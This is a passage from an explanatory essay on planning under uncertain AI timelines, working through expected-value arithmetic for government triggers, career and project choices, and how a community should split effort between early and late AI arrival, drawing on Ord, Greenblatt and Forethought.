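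Switching from the early trigger to the late one cuts the share of alarms that are false from two in three to less than half, but raises the chance of a missed danger from 1% to 4%. The early trigger has the lower expected loss whenever the danger would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as the response. A catastrophe would do far more than that, so a trigger can be the right choice even if most of its alarms are false.

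That calculation leaves out the trust lost through false alarms. Officials who have responded to two false alarms may ignore the third alarm. A government can reduce this problem by setting two triggers: an early one for cheap steps, such as extra testing and drafting, and a later one for expensive or irreversible steps.

Waiting for information can also be worthwhile. Suppose AI progress has a 50% chance of accelerating, which would cause a loss of 100 without a programme that costs 40. Acting now prevents the whole loss. If the government waits until it knows whether progress will accelerate, it spends the 40 only half the time, but late action leaves part of the loss. If that part is 30, waiting costs 35 on average (half of 70) and is the better choice. If it is 50, waiting costs 45 on average and the government should act now. Preparing while waiting can be better than either option.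 If spending 5 today on drafting and contracts cuts the remaining loss to 10, the average total is 30 (5 plus half of 50).

appliedAI Institute sorts its proposals for European governments in a similar way. Of 33 measures in its August 2026 outlook, it marks 20 as worth doing at any pace of progress. Another eight depend on progress at least continuing at its recent pace, to which it gives a 95% chance, and five are only for faster progress, at 45%. The last group includes emergency fiscal measures and plans for sudden job losses, which a government could prepare now and hold in reserve. It also includes mechanisms for a rapid response to unexpected jumps in capability. Those are a poor candidate for waiting, because a government that starts building them after the jump will probably finish too late.

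## Choosing projects and careers when the date is unknown

A government can prepare several responses to AI and choose between them later. But someone deciding whether to write a book, start a PhD or move into AI policy has to commit years to one choice, and AI might transform the world before the work produces any benefit. Most writing on this problem is for people who want the arrival of advanced AI to go well, but the same arithmetic applies to any long project that could become useless if advanced AI arrives early.

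### What a project is worth

A project's expected value is a sum over all the possible arrival dates:

value = Σ (probability of the date) × (influence in that world) × (what the project has delivered by then).

Influence here means how much difference a given amount of work makes if AI arrives on a particular date. It is greater when few other people are working on the problem, or when there is more danger to remove.

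In his Forethought essay, Ord applies this kind of reasoning to writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to matter, including planning, getting a publishing deal, writing, printing and a year or more to influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book is worthless when transformative AI comes first, and its influence doesn't otherwise depend on timing, its expected value is about 80% of what it would be without that risk. Ord used to think it was too late for him to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

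The choice between a quick project and a slow one can depend on how much more influence people have if AI arrives early. Suppose a quick project yields 1 whenever AI arrives, while a slow one yields 3, but only if AI takes more than five years. With a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years and equal influence at all dates, the slow project has an expected value of 2.4 and the quick one has 1. If influence is *L* times greater when AI arrives early, the quick project's expected value becomes 0.2*L* + 0.8, while the slow one's stays at 2.4. The two are equal when *L* is 8, and the quick project is better when *L* is higher.

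More generally, if the slow project yields *m* and the chance of early arrival is *p*, the quick project is better when *L* exceeds (*m* − 1)(1 − *p*)/*p*. The table gives this threshold for several cases.

| Yield of the slow project | 10% chance of early arrival | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 81 | 36 | 9 |

A threshold below 1 means that the quick project wins even if influence is somewhat smaller in the early world.

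The yield should include the chance of failure. In an interview on *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord describes someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035. His distribution implies a very roughly 37% chance that transformative AI arrives by then, so the plan has about a 31% chance of working in time. Assuming equal influence at all dates and no benefit from the years spent working towards the post, the post would have to be worth more than three times as much as the quick alternative to be the better choice.

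### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord's advice to governments to hedge against early AI also applies to universities and civil society, because the world would be least prepared if AI arrived early. He would put somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone justifies. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge enough, and that some have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

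Ord also wants some people to keep doing work that pays off late, such as founding organisations, building research fields and training students. Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to charity. About ten years ago, Ord had to ask the researcher Allan Dafoe what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

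These examples show that slow projects can yield far more than quick ones, but not how often they do, because Ord chose successes. If one new organisation in five yields 15 and the others yield nothing, the average is 3, and a founder should compare that average with the quick alternative.

Late arrival also changes which work is useful. The leading companies and politicians may be different by then, and Ord thinks national or international projects are more likely to have replaced companies at the frontier. A European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI arrives in two years, but could be very important if it takes ten. Ord therefore advises people to put less into plans that depend on who is in charge now, and to stay open to policies that have no chance today. He also warns them against giving up their principles to please today's leaders, and against making claims that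 would damage their own credibility if AI came late.

One of his examples is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for ways to build AI with stronger safety guarantees. If recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) works next year, Bengio's work will probably be too late. But if governments become open to delaying superintelligence in ten years, a safer way of eventually getting its benefits may make them more likely to agree.

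### The case for concentrating on short timelines

The most popular reply to Ord's essay came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who agreed with much of it but argued that most people should focus on short timelines. According to 80,000 Hours, he puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

He argues mainly that people can have more influence if AI arrives early. Few people are preparing for early arrival, so each additional person makes more difference. The companies, technology and politics would be close to today's, so people can design their work for conditions they already know. He also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. Finally, he thinks people do better work on concrete, near-term problems, while a theorist with 15 years to work can more easily drift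 into something useless.

If these reasons are independent, their effects multiply. If fewer workers, better targeting and greater danger each made work twice as effective, influence in the early world would be eight times as great, which is the threshold in the example. In practice the reasons probably overlap, and nobody has measured any of them.

Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late. A team that learns to test today's models can later test different ones, whereas a ten-year plan may have achieved nothing after three years. In the example, if the quick project yields 2 instead of 1 when AI comes late, because its staff move on to new problems, the threshold for influence falls from 8 to 4.

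### Whether early worlds offer more influence

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares how much influence people could have if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. It accepts that the early scenario is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, but gives reasons why influence could still be greater if automation comes later.

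A later date would give people more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which funds and does much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between 2 and 6. But governments and other donors would probably also spend more by then, so the community might provide a smaller share of the total. It might also lose its close ties to the leading AI companies, especially if governments took over or China moved ahead.

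The other reason is that preventing an AI takeover may do more good if advanced AI arrives later. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes power or civilisation collapses in a war. Two of the researchers separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. Their estimates were 29% and 54% higher for arrival in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because they thought a sudden, early arrival would make extreme concentration of power more likely. By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

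The researchers have little confidence in these numbers, and say that estimating on a different day could have reversed the order. The differences are also small compared with the eightfold gap in the example. The more useful result is that the best date to aim for depends on the kind of work:

- Experienced people who can start reducing takeover risk now probably have most influence if AI comes within a few years.
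- Funders working on the same risk should look closer to 2035, because new organisations and researchers can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice.
- People trying to improve what happens after a takeover has been avoided should tentatively look beyond ten years. Their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which the researchers think is more likely if AI comes late.

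### Probabilities, influence and available projects

Ord and Greenblatt disagree about probabilities, but their numbers differ partly because they are forecasting different events. Ord's one in five is for transformative AI, while Greenblatt's 50% is for the full automation of AI research, which could happen years earlier. The relevant deadline for a project is the date after which it can no longer help. For someone trying to influence how companies automate their research, that may be when the research is fully automated, while a book for the general public might still be useful until transformative AI arrives.

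If the early chance is 50% instead of 20%, the threshold for a slow project that yields 3 falls from 8 to 2, so Greenblatt would need only a twofold advantage in influence to be right about such projects. For a slow project that yields 10, he would still need a ninefold advantage. Better forecasts could narrow the disagreement about probabilities, but they wouldn't show how much influence one person has in each world. Estimating that would take other evidence, such as how many people work on each problem and whether companies adopt what they produce.

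Ord and Greenblatt also have different people in mind. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord accepted most of Greenblatt's reasons and said he had perhaps focused too much on the chance that AI would overtake a slow project. He thinks Greenblatt himself is right to focus on short timelines, and that the reasons apply well to someone already doing AI safety research but less well to someone with an unusually good chance of reaching a senior government job.

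Ord's numerical estimate narrows the gap between him and Greenblatt further. He guesses that if a person's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once timelines are considered. So even if everyone's best option were of this kind, only about half of people should stay with it, which is not far from Greenblatt's claim that most people should focus on short timelines.

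### Choosing actions that suit any date

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think focusing on dates is a mistake. They argue that the danger is already clear enough to act on, and that people should pick work that helps whether AI arrives in two years or twenty. They think a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. They also complain that people abandon good projects that would peak around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which often turn out to be worse.

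The formula supports part of this complaint. Many projects deliver something every year, so early AI would cut them short without wiping out what they had already achieved. Small changes in a forecast also rarely change which project is better. In the original example, with equal influence at all dates, the slow project is better until the chance of early arrival exceeds two-thirds, so someone whose estimate rose from 20% to 50% after reading the news should carry on with the slow project.

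But an action that helps on every timeline isn't necessarily the best one. The quick project in the example yields 1 whenever AI arrives, and is still worse than the alternative by 2.4 to 1. Campaigners for a pause also have to choose between a protest next month and a movement that might take ten years to build, and that choice depends on when AI arrives. It seems sensible to work out roughly which probability would change the decision, and then ignore forecasts that don't cross it.

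### Dividing the work

A community can prepare for several dates at once because work on each has diminishing returns. The first ten people who plan for early arrival will probably find more valuable things to do than the next thousand. People often assume that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same value. If so, the best division gives each problem a share of effort proportional to its importance multiplied by the chance that the work will matter.

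In a comment, Ord applies this to the related question of whether to work now on problems that AI may later solve by itself. If a problem has a 50% chance of receiving so much AI work that today's efforts become irrelevant, it should still get half as much effort as an equally important problem without that risk. If the chance is 90%, it should still get a tenth as much.

The same calculation works for arrival dates. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and some work helps only if arrival is early and some only if it is late. If both kinds of work are equally effective when they help, 20% of the community's effort should go to early arrival. If the work for early arrival is four times as effective, for example because the danger is greater, the weights are 0.2 × 4 and 0.8 × 1, so each kind should get half. If it is eight times as effective, it should get two-thirds. These multipliers shouldn't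 include neglect, because logarithmic returns already account for it.

One person usually can't do enough work to use up the best opportunities for either early or late AI arrival, so splitting their time between the two brings little benefit. It can also greatly reduce what they achieve. Half a PhD or half a book is worth much less than half of a finished one, and a civil servant who keeps leaving for urgent projects may never reach a senior post. One person will therefore often do best to specialise, even though the community as a whole shouldn't.

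If the community has divided its people about right, another person of average ability adds about as much on either side, and personal fit should decide where they go. If one side is short of people, they should lean towards it, but a large difference in fit can still outweigh the shortage. A good policy researcher with contacts in today's AI companies and a student who could found a new field should probably make different choices, even if they expect the same timeline.

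Funders can divide their money more easily than one person can divide a career, and they can also save some of it for later. But how useful those savings are also depends on when AI comes. Forethought points out that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI comes soon, when there would be least time to spend the proceeds well. Over a longer period, those companies might lose their lead or their shares might crash. A funder who holds such shares may therefore need to diversify, and to start building organisations that could use much more money at short notice.

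Advice given to thousands of people, like a funder's decision, can move a large part of the community at once. Ord objects to blanket statements that everyone should do only work that pays off within a year. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, hadn't heard anyone go that far, and suggested that people who sound like this may just be exasperated by how little urgency they see elsewhere. An adviser could instead ask each person how long their plan needs, what it would achieve along the way and how much better it is than their best quick option. The adviser also needs to know what everyone else is doing. If nearly all of last year's clients went into work that assumes AI will arrive by 2030, the adviser should probably tell the next client with a strong ten-year plan that it is worth the risk.
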